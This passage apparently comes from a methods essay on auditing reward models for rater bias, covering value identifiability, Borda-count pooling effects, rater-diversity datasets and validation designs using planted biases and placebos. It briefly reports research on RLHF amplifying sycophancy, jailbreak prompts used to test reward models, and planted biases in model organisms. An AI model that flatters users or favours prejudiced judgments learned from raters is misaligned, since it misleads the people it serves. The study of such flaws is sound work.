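Now suppose both raters learn that a housing lawyer has checked the two responses and found them equally accurate. If they believe this, b falls to zero. The second rater then chooses standard English 50% of the time, while the first still chooses it 73% of the time. Labels collected after giving the raters this information can therefore distinguish the two, which no number of ordinary labels could do.

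The second rater made these choices because they cared about accuracy and held a belief about who writes accurately. That belief may be a prejudice, so finding it would not show that the rater was unbiased.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people with different beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities significantly changed which of its behaviours they preferred. The study did not cover dialect or writing style, so we still don't know how often raters use style as a clue to accuracy. NVIDIA let its raters check facts on the internet, which should have reduced their need to guess.

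### Can behaviour alone separate values from mistakes?

The housing lawyer helps only if one assumes that raters choose better when they know more. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, not the reward function or the planner.

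For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. The proof is short: take a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person values. A rater who always chooses standard English therefore has at least three possible descriptions:

| What the rater values | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Standard English | Picks the response they value more |
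| Dialect | Picks the response they value less |
| Neither | Picks standard English out of habit |

All three predict the same choice for every pair, so more pairs would not help tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest description does little to rule out the second one, absurd as it looks. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description. By that measure, the second is almost as simple as the first, because a program can reverse both the values and the way of choosing with very little extra code. The third can be simpler than any realistic account of a person, because it only has to reproduce the behaviour, while a realistic account must also specify the person's values and the size of every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann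 prove the result about reversed values, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex, and support this with evidence that human biases are complicated.

They also give an example in which both descriptions are plausible. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one unlikely hand would beat it, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe his confidence means he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. An observer would normally watch what Alice did when she knew Bob's cards, but interpreting that would again require assumptions about how people act on what they want.

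Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that values can be known. People judge one another's aims all the time and often agree, so they must share what the paper calls *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that the rest can be inferred from a few such assumptions and enough data.

Interpreting a reward model's scores as values already assumes that raters are more likely to choose what they value more and that their errors are random. This rules out a rater who values dialect but always picks against it. But it also rules out systematic errors, so an auditor who relies on it has to count every habit, instruction and false belief as a value. A weaker assumption is that people usually choose what they think is better when they have time and know the relevant facts. An auditor who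 adopts it can treat the choices made after the lawyer's check as better evidence than the earlier ones. The conclusion is then partial and depends on an explicit assumption that critics can dispute.

### Which extra data would narrow the possibilities?

*Repeat judgments* would show how much of the disagreement lies within individual raters. If 73% of labels favour response A because each rater picks it 73% of the time, raters would repeat their earlier choices only about 61% of the time. If instead 73% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B, every rater would repeat their earlier choice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats can't detect a steady difference in interpretation, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean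 comforting will look consistent.

*Written reasons* can reveal a rule or belief that the label doesn't show, such as "this sounds like someone who doesn't know the law". Raters' explanations often mention the features that predict their choices, but are not a reliable record of what caused those choices. Wu asked 50 people to compare 20 pairs of responses each. On four of the pairs, the next page presented the rejected response as the person's choice and asked them to explain it. People failed to report the swap 91% of the time. One person compared answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the one they had rejected, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. Some people may have noticed and kept quiet, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps. But people can evidently explain a choice fluently without remembering why they made it.

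Guidelines can affect raters' explanations as well as their choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset, 90.1% of the written reasons mentioned qualities close to those in the guidelines and only 5.9% mentioned style. The paper credits the guidelines with keeping raters focused on substance. Raters who knew they were supposed to judge substance might also have left style out of their explanations even when it swayed them. Written reasons are therefore most useful as suggestions for what to test, for example by editing one feature of a response and asking the same raters to choose again.

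*Guideline texts* would show which preferences in the labels a developer asked for, but they are hard to get. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT and later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy and put it back online. With dated versions, an auditor could check whether raters' choices changed when a rule did. Having raters judge the same pairs under two sets of instructions would be even better. If they rejected the dialect version of the deposit advice under both sets, again a week later, and even after learning that the two versions were equally accurate, the most plausible explanation would be a preference for standard English.

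## Whose values does a reward model trained on many raters show?

A reward model usually trains on labels from hundreds or thousands of people, with no record of who gave which label. So even if an auditor had shown that some raters reject dialect for its own sake, those raters might be a small minority or nearly everyone.

Suppose a fifth of the raters always reject the dialect version of the deposit advice, and the rest have no preference and choose at random. Standard English then wins 60% of the comparisons, just as it would if every rater mildly preferred it. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) compares pooled training to assuming a single user with the population's average preference, and in this example no rater has that preference.

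### How pooled choices become a ranking

When there are more than two responses, pooling can also change which one comes first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't see, such as the rater's identity. They proved that a reward model trained on such labels ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response a is

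BC(a) = (1/n) × (sum of p(a, b) over all other responses b)

where n is the number of responses and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons with b that a wins. The result follows from how training balances the scores. When the loss is as low as possible, each response's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones, so a response with a higher total must have a higher score. The predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong.

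For example, suppose raters compare three replies to a question about medication. Reply A answers directly, B answers with caveats, and C declines to answer. 60% of the raters rank A first, B second and C third. The other 40%, who are more cautious, rank B first, C second and A third.

| Reply | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (direct) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
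| B (with caveats) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C (declines) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B comes first, although most raters prefer A to B and most prefer A to the third reply. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of research on learned voting rules, notes that the Borda count can fail to pick an option that wins every head-to-head comparison, and that reward models inherit this flaw.

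Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these shares puts B's score about 0.31 above A's, which predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A. The true figure is 40%, so an auditor who relied on the scores would wrongly conclude that most raters prefer B.

B wins because every rater prefers it to C. If the developer had left out C, the reply that declined to answer, raters would have compared only A and B, and A would have come first. The order of two responses can therefore depend on what else the developer put in the dataset, even if the raters' values stay the same.

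Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and A would win. Few paid raters know enough about the training to try this, but a group of users on a public voting site might.

The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a model that can give each response any score. Real datasets have only a few responses per prompt, and the model has to generalise across prompts, so it follows the Borda count only approximately. With two responses, the Borda count and majority vote always agree. But direct answers, caveats and refusals recur across many prompts, so a similar effect could occur between these kinds of response.

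Pooled choices also don't show how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of the applicants come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information has a value of 10 for each low-income student and −1 for everyone else, because it wastes their time. If 20% of the applicants have low incomes, the average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of the labels favor leaving it out. The researchers prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average value from choices alone, even with unlimited data.

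They also measured the effect of pooling in HH-RLHF. They trained one reward model on its helpfulness labels, one on its harmlessness labels and one on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, and the harmlessness model did so 3.7% of the time. The pooled model did so 25.1% of the time, a compromise that matches neither set of labels. The two sets conflicted because their raters were given different instructions, but training would pool raters' conflicting values in the same way.

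Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. They calculate how much of the total variation in scores comes from differences between responses, and attribute the rest to hidden context. In one version of the method, the share from differences between responses was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. An auditor could use this figure to detect conflicting standards without knowing who gave which label. It would not show which raters disagreed, or whether some were just inconsistent.

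### The ecological fallacy

Without records of the raters, researchers can still test which social groups a reward model agrees with. Treating the best-matching group as a description of the raters is a form of the *ecological fallacy*, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from figures about groups. The sociologist William Robinson gave the standard example in 1950, using the 1930 US census. Immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country, but states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates because immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was high.

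A reward model's scores can match the survey answers of retired farmers even if no retired farmers rated the responses. The raters may have been other people with similar opinions, or the match may come from the base model.

Opinions are also weak clues to group membership, because people within a group differ so much. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain only about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, and about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, and 60% of its members hold an opinion that 50% of everyone else holds. Learning that a person holds the opinion raises the chance that they belong to the group from 10% to about 12%.

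An auditor can't avoid the problem by asking a language model to answer as a member of the group. When the researchers did this, political views seemed to explain 60% to 69% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles.

### Reward models and survey answers

The most detailed comparison of reward models with social groups is by Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*. Elle tested seven open reward models on 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans, covering 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and region. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle turned the scores into shares that add up to 1:

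share of answer c = e^(score of c) / (sum of e^(score) over all answers)

The alignment between a model and a group is then the average over all questions of

1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of answers and W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's shares and the group's. This distance measures how much of the total would have to move along the scale of answers, and how far, to turn one set of shares into the other. An alignment of 1 means identical shares. An alignment of 0 means that the model and the group put everything on opposite ends of the scale.

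Alignment depended far more on the model than on the group. Elle repeated the test with PRISM's respondents, using a different distance measure because the answers had no natural order. Alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for a model called Beaver to 0.930 for the larger of two Pythia-based models from the OpenAssistant project.

Some of this difference may have nothing to do with opinions. Suppose a group's answers to a four-point question split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A reward model that scores all four answers equally has an alignment of 0.83, while one that gives the group's favourite answer the entire share has an alignment of only 0.67. The formula that converts scores into shares gives nearly equal shares when the scores are close together, and gives the top answer almost the entire share when they are far apart. Since reward models use very different scales, a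 model can align well simply because its scores are close together.

Elle puts more weight on the order in which each model ranks the groups. This order was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Overall, the models matched people from the American South with less formal education best. They matched certain religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well.

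The headline result rests on two of the less consistent traits, education and region, which had rank correlations of only 0.42 and 0.45, compared with 0.91 for income and 0.83 for political party. The order of the groups could also depend on how alignment is calculated. If most of a model's shares are nearly equal, it will align better with groups whose members are divided than with groups whose members mostly agree. People with extreme political views probably agree with one another more than most groups do, which would explain their low rank. A simple check would be to calculate each group's alignment with a model that scores every answer equally. If the groups came out in much the same order, the ranking would be weak evidence of the reward models' opinions.

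### Does the match say anything about the raters?

Nothing suggests that less-educated Southerners labelled much of the data behind these seven models. OpenAssistant, which produced three of them, collected its labels from volunteers on the internet, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes these volunteers as unrepresentative. Starling learned from AI feedback, and UltraRM comes from the team behind UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. The models ranked the groups in a similar order despite these different sources of labels, so the cause is more likely something they share, such as similar pretraining text or the test itself.

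Research on chatbots seems to show the opposite. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that training on human feedback moved language models toward the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated Americans, according to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). Both findings could be correct, because the studies tested different models and a chatbot's answers are a different measurement from a reward model's scores. But a researcher who inferred the raters' background from the group each model matched best would reach opposite conclusions from the two studies.

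Elle also added descriptions of a person to the questions, such as their age or region, to see whether the models would adopt that group's opinions. This hardly changed how closely the models' opinions matched the group's, and most models matched better without the descriptions. An auditor therefore can't recover a group's preferences from these models just by naming the group in the prompt.

The models are also old. Most date from 2023, and Elle ran them between March and November 2024. The results may therefore not describe the reward models that companies use now. Elle planned to repeat the tests on newer models.

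### Datasets that identify their raters

Researchers can study differences between raters directly if a dataset records who gave each label. HH-RLHF does not, but PRISM and Community Alignment do.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Labels linked to raters | No | Yes | Yes |
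| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries. Participants completed a survey about themselves and how a chatbot should behave, then talked to chatbots about topics they chose and rated the replies on a slider. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes a good reply, so following guidelines can't explain their choices.

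Survey participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful replies at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little variation. They disagreed more about the importance of aligning a chatbot with values, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. These ratings were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for preferring a reply. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the choice of chatbots or the design of the task may explain the mismatch. Even so, a group's survey answers are an uncertain guide to the labels its members would give.

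PRISM's participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, disproportionately white, Western and educated. Its British and American samples roughly match those countries' populations by age, ethnicity and gender. Because participants wrote their own prompts, a difference between two groups' labels may also come from the subjects they discussed. Community Alignment's shared prompts remove this problem for part of the data, since many people chose among the same responses.

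### How much do individual raters differ?

Movva and colleagues, who developed WIMHF, used the Community Alignment dataset to estimate how each feature affects each rater's preferences. Raters differed most about formatting. On average, they preferred lists to prose, but an estimated 18% preferred prose. Averaging over all raters hides this minority. Yet adjusting the predictions to each rater's taste in formatting improved AUC by at most 1.1%.

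Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for individual differences of any kind. They started from the internal numbers that an existing reward model computes for each response, and learned a few directions in those numbers that help predict choices. Each rater u then has a list of weights on these directions:

weights of rater u = w + d(u)

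Here w is the same for everyone and d(u) is rater u's departure from it. Setting every d(u) to zero leaves a single reward model for the whole population. If this lowers accuracy on new pairs, the departures contained real information about individuals.

Adding individual weights to the shared ones hardly changed accuracy. For 200 Community Alignment raters with a median of 225 pairs each, the difference was 0.07 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The shared weights alone beat the original reward model by about 3 points, even for raters whose labels were not used in training. Using five pairs to learn how a new rater differs from the shared weights made predictions 1.2 points worse, because it mostly fitted noise. Individual weights gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

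Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method could detect differences by creating artificial raters with known and often opposite preferences. Predictions from a rater's own weights were about 40 points more accurate than predictions from another rater's. They also planted opposite preferences for two groups in PRISM's data, which raised accuracy from 54% to about 83%. The method can therefore find strong differences, but it could still miss weaker ones. Even among the artificial raters, it matched only about half to their own preferences.

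Eldagla and colleagues found an error in earlier work that shows why such controls matter. The public code for LoRe, a method for personalising reward models, stored chosen responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected response from its punctuation. Correcting this reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from.

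Movva and colleagues' small gain is compatible with Eldagla and colleagues' null result, because a test of one feature on which raters strongly disagree can find a difference that a broad search misses. Raters may also still disagree despite the null result. The shared weights predicted only about 67% of choices, and the rest could reflect carelessness, reasons specific to a prompt, or differences in values too subtle for the method to detect.

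### Differences between groups

Demographic traits add little when predicting individual choices. Verhoeven and colleagues found that information about PRISM's raters only modestly predicted how well reward models learned those raters' labels. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) cites an experiment in which a language model trained to predict individual raters' judgments did no better when given the raters' demographics.

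Groups can still differ on average. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. Everyone rated responses from the same pool, so the groups did not differ in the topics they chose. The researchers report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

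These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe changes in the odds of a higher rating, which sound larger than the matching changes in probability. If a woman has a 50% chance of giving a response at least a certain toxicity rating, a man with 18% lower odds would have a 45% chance.

Members of the same group also disagreed widely. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Within groups, α ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A reward model trained only on conservatives' labels would still average over people who often disagree.

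Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train separate models on each group's ratings. These models were chatbots, not reward models with a scoring head. Averaged over seven base models, the chatbots trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or on white participants' instead of Black participants', made the chatbots about 5 points more emotionally aware. GPT-4o-mini scored the chatbots, so the results also depend on its standard of emotional awareness.

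Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the responses than white participants did, but the chatbots trained on Black participants' ratings showed less of it than those trained on white participants' ratings, possibly because ratings from people who already find most replies emotionally aware do less to make a model more expressive. The ratings recorded how much emotional awareness participants perceived, not how much they wanted, so the chatbots' behavior doesn't show that Black participants cared less about it.

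## What study would show that the method works?

Researchers can trust an audit of a reward model only if it gives the right answer in cases where they already know it. To check this, they could train reward models on labels with a planted bias of known size and on labels without that bias, compare two groups of raters across several base models, and finally show the same texts to the raters themselves. They should write down in advance what would count as failure at each step. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do this for their proposed audit of rater stress, specifying five predictions and minimum effect sizes.

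### Planting a bias of known size

In the deposit example, the researchers would collect pairs of responses that give equally good advice, one in standard English and one in dialect, and mix them with ordinary preference pairs. They would then use software to simulate the raters. The software would give every response a value for quality, add a bonus b to responses in standard English, and choose one response from each pair at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model.

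| Planted bias b | Share choosing standard English | Score gap in the audit (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.78 |

The random draw is essential because if the higher-scoring response always won, a bias of 0.1 and a bias of 0.8 would produce identical labels for responses of equal quality. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes artificial datasets with and without this randomness. In one, choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and in the other, the better item always wins. *ABC-Align* (2026) adjusts the strength of a bias in a similar way. Its true preferences are a list of 20 weights w, and its biased labels come from the weights w + μv, where v is a random direction and μ sets the strength. Both experiments use lists of numbers instead of texts, so they show how to make the labels but not whether a reward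 model would learn the bias from language.

The invented score gaps in the table follow a straight line:

gap = 0.30 + 0.6b

The reward model's gap grows by only 0.6 for each unit of planted bias b, and it is 0.30 even when b is zero. An auditor who read a gap of 0.42 as the bias itself would report about twice the true value. Using the line, the auditor can calculate the true bias as (0.42 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 0.2. Calibration fails if the gap doesn't rise steadily with b, or if the line changes so much between training runs that no single correction works.

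Even a well-calibrated audit has a detection floor, which could be defined as the smallest bias it finds in 80% of training runs. The floor depends partly on the number of labels. With n pairs that differ in dialect, the share of labels favoring standard English has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. Distinguishing 55% from 50% by two standard errors therefore takes 400 pairs, and distinguishing 52.5% from 50% takes 1,600. Real preference datasets contain very little dialect, so the researchers should repeat the test with perhaps 50 such pairs. The standard error would then be about 7 percentage points, and only a strong bias would be detectable.

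More labels can't remove the rest of the floor. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other doesn't. It proves that the score gap matches the direction of the raters' bias if that bias is larger than the reward model's average error on such pairs. If raters favour standard English by 3 percentage points and the model's predictions are off by 5 points on average, the gap could point the wrong way, even with unlimited labels.

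The study also needs labels in which standard English wins for a reason other than dialect. The simulated raters could ignore dialect and choose the more accurate advice, while the researchers put more errors into the dialect versions. These raters have no bias against dialect, so the audit should find none. If it still finds a large gap in scores between equally accurate texts, the auditor would wrongly blame the raters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's results on correlated qualities suggest that the method will often fail this test.

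### What have planted biases shown so far?

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports that reward models trained on labels that favoured the keyword "AI" scored the response containing it higher in 62.6% to 96.8% of pairs, compared with 12.9% to 30.3% for outside models. Scoring pairs of responses can therefore reveal the direction of a planted bias, but these win rates don't show how accurately the method measures its size.

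*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports an experiment that planted preferences to counter unwanted ones. The researchers added training pairs in which a response with a certain feature, such as jargon, lost to one without it. The retrained models disagreed with people less often about vagueness (by 22.8 points) and jargon (by 17.1 points). But disagreement rose for two features that the original models had not favoured more than people did, from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. Labels about a feature change its score, but researchers have to measure the size of the change separately for each feature.

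Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, planted biases in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They reversed either 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses or 4.17% to favour flattering and agreeable ones, and trained a reward model on the result. They then tried to find the reversed labels by estimating how much each training label increased the model's errors on a small reference set without the bias.

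The method separated reversed labels from the others with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery. Flattery may be harder to find because it depends on context, but Min and colleagues also reversed fewer labels for it, so the difference can't be attributed to the kind of bias alone. A reference set of as few as 50 examples was enough, but using examples from a different dataset reduced the AUC for length to 0.620.

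This method finds suspicious labels but doesn't measure a score gap, so it can't replace an audit. It can help explain a gap if the researcher has the labels. When Min and colleagues applied it to the original labels, people judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

How easily an auditor finds a bias also depends on the group it concerns. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes language models with planted biases about race, gender or age, which an automated auditor tried to identify. On average, the auditor was most accurate for race and least accurate for age. Tools for examining a model's internal workings improved its results for race but worsened them for age. For one model with an age bias, such a tool lowered the auditor's score from 3.11 to 1.00 on a five-point scale. These were language models, not reward models, but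 the result is a good reason not to assume that a calibration for dialect also holds for names or age. Likewise, results from the test with planted "authority" words in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* may not hold for other values.

### Placebo training

The gap of 0.30 at zero bias in the invented example shows why the study needs a placebo. One option is to shuffle the labels, so that chance decides which response in each pair counts as chosen. Any gap that remains can't come from the raters, because the data no longer contains their choices. But shuffled labels also train the reward model to score all responses about equally, so its gaps may look small only because all its scores are close together.

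A second placebo avoids this by shuffling the labels only on pairs that differ in dialect, or by leaving those pairs out. If the gap is 0.42 with all the real labels and 0.30 with this placebo, only 0.12 comes from choices between dialect and standard English. The remaining 0.30 may come from the base model or from raters' choices in other pairs, for example if they rejected spelling mistakes and the reward model treats dialect as misspelled. Either way, it is not evidence that raters chose against dialect. The audit fails if the gap with real labels is no larger than the gaps from repeated placebo runs.

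Kumar and colleagues unintentionally ran something close to such a placebo. Statements such as "I am a woman." must be very rare in the chatbot responses of Anthropic's data, so the labels can contain little information about them. Adding the statements still changed the accuracy of reward models trained on the full dataset by around 10% on average.

Placebos also guard against false findings by auditors. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), an automated auditor questioned language models with planted preferences for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. In about 25% of sessions, it reported a bias towards nuclear energy that nobody had planted. If five independent sessions each had a 25% chance of this mistake, the chance of at least one false report would be 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The researchers therefore counted how often the auditor found the same preference in separate sessions, instead of accepting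 a single positive result.

### Two groups of raters, several base models

The next step is a crossed design with real raters. The researchers recruit two pools, P and Q, for example people who grew up speaking African American English and people who didn't. Both pools judge the same pairs under the same guidelines. Nobody should judge responses to their own prompts, because people may favour answers that agree with what they wrote, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* points out. The researchers then train every base model on each pool's labels, using equal numbers of labels and several random seeds.

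Suppose these are the average score gaps, where a positive number means that standard English scores higher:

| | Pool P | Pool Q | P minus Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Base model 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

An auditor with only base model 1 would conclude that pool Q prefers standard English, and one with only base model 2 would conclude that it prefers dialect. But both would find that P leans 0.2 further toward standard English than Q does.

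The simplest explanation is that the base model and the raters each contribute a fixed amount:

gap = (contribution of the base model) + (contribution of the pool)

Subtracting one pool's gap from the other's cancels the base model's contribution and leaves the difference between the pools, but it doesn't show how far either pool leans on its own. If base model 1 contributes 0.4 and base model 2 contributes nothing, then P leans toward standard English by 0.1 and Q leans toward dialect by 0.1. If base model 1 contributes nothing and base model 2 contributes −0.4, both pools lean toward standard English, P by 0.5 and Q by 0.3. Both sets of values fit all four gaps exactly. Adding base models wouldn't show which set is right, because each adds another unknown contribution.

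A placebo run could in principle measure the base model's contribution, but only if training on real labels leaves that contribution unchanged. This is doubtful, because the gap between Llama and Gemma in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* narrowed during training.

The subtraction also assumes, most importantly, that there is no interaction, meaning that every base model responds to the two pools' labels in the same way. If reward models built on base model 2 reflected only half of the difference between the pools' labels, the pools would differ by 0.1 there instead of 0.2. That would be tolerable, because the direction of the difference would stay the same. The method would have failed if the direction reversed from one base model to another.

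*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) contains a real example of both outcomes. The researchers aligned four language models with Democrats and with Republicans, and scored them on validation, a measure of sycophancy. The training methods were direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons, and supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example responses.

| Base model | Democrats, preference optimization | Republicans, preference optimization | Difference | Difference with fine-tuning |
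|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.60 | 2.31 | 0.29 | −0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.96 | 2.65 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.66 | 2.54 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 3.50 | 3.14 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

With preference optimization, the Democratic version scored higher for all four base models, even though its score ranged from 2.60 to 3.50. With fine-tuning, the difference changed sign. The preference optimization result is probably more relevant because reward models also learn from comparisons, but researchers would have to check this for reward models.

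The study also assumes that the pools differ only in who the raters are. Kumar and colleagues combined seven base models with several sets of labels, but the voters on each forum had read different comments, so differences between forums can't be attributed to the voters alone. Ali and colleagues came closer, collecting equal numbers of ratings from each social group and using seven base models, though they trained chatbots rather than reward models. Their results also show that researchers must process both pools' labels the same way. Keeping every rating, including conflicting ones, reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote did, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a yes-or-no scale.

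The study also needs enough training runs. Suppose the gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each of the four combinations has five seeds. The average difference between the pools then has a standard error of 0.1/√5, or about 0.045, so a difference of 0.2 is easy to detect. But the standard error of the interaction is twice as large, about 0.09, so the study could miss an interaction of 0.18. The experiments in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* used fixed seeds, so they can't show how much such gaps vary by chance.

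The difference between P and Q could also depend on which people happened to end up in each pool, and changing the seed doesn't measure that. To measure it, the researchers can mix all the raters, split them at random into two new pools and train again. If random pools often differ by 0.2, the difference between P and Q isn't evidence about dialect speakers.

Finally, the researchers must compare the pools on the cue itself. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that two pools of annotators disagreed strongly about individual items but ranked six language models in the same order. Jha estimates that changing pools would almost certainly alter the ranking if there were twenty models instead of six. Two reward models that rank chatbots identically may likewise have learned from raters with quite different preferences.

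### Asking the raters themselves

So far the study shows that labels can change the reward models' scores and that labels from two pools of raters change them differently. To check that the scores match the raters' values, the researchers can run a correspondence audit on the raters, using the same texts that the reward models scored.

Showing a rater both versions of the deposit advice side by side would reveal the purpose of the test. Instead, each rater sees one version, chosen at random, next to a third response that stays the same. Suppose the standard version beats the third response 60% of the time and the dialect version beats it 50% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the raters' own gap is

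log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.5/0.5) ≈ 0.41

The researchers can compare this directly with the reward model's gap after calibration. With 400 judgments of each version, the 10-point difference in win rates has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the test is practical for a few cues but not for hundreds.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* is the closest existing study, although its judges were not the original raters. Its reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did but disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the individual pairs, so matching averages aren't enough. Some of this disagreement is noise, because each majority came from only three people. Researchers should compare the raters' gaps with the models' gaps across many texts and at least 20 or so cues. If the two are unrelated, the method doesn't measure raters' preferences, however well it did with planted biases.

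If researchers can question the raters directly, they usually should, because the raters' answers don't depend on the base model. A reward model is still useful when the raters are no longer available. Researchers can also use it to screen thousands of cues and then test only the most suspicious ones on people. Developers have a reason to measure the model's lean whatever the raters think, because the chatbot learns from the model's scores.

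### Would the result hold for other texts?

A method that works on one set of texts may fail on another. ArmoRM, the reward model that supplied most of the labels in the Skywork collection, gives each response 19 scores with names such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity, and combines them into one. An informal audit in 2026 tested whether each named score predicted people's choices. To pass, a score had to be higher for the chosen response in at least 65% of pairs, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

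| Test pairs | Named scores that passed |
|---|---|
| 800 pairs from HH-RLHF | 1 of 19 |
| 2,985 pairs from RewardBench | 17 of 19 |
| 799 pairs from HelpSteer2 | 18 of 19 |

Readability was the only score that passed on HH-RLHF and the only one that failed on HelpSteer2. The helpfulness score favoured the chosen response in 42.9% of the HH-RLHF pairs. This doesn't necessarily mean the score is defective, because the audit used the first 800 pairs instead of a random sample, and raters in part of HH-RLHF had to choose the less harmful response, which is often the less helpful one.

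The choice of test pairs mattered most for verbosity. The verbosity score was higher for the chosen response in 39% of the HH-RLHF pairs, but higher for the wordier response in 95% of 200 HelpSteer2 pairs that differed in little besides verbosity. The score measured verbosity reasonably well, but verbosity did not decide the choices in HH-RLHF.

A score can also pass such a test without measuring what its name suggests. On pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness score picked the better response 67% of the time, compared with 72% for the engagement score and 71% for the safety score. With about 200 pairs, these differences could be due to chance, but the helpfulness score showed no advantage over the other two. A validation study should therefore include cues unrelated to the planted bias and check that their gaps stay the same.

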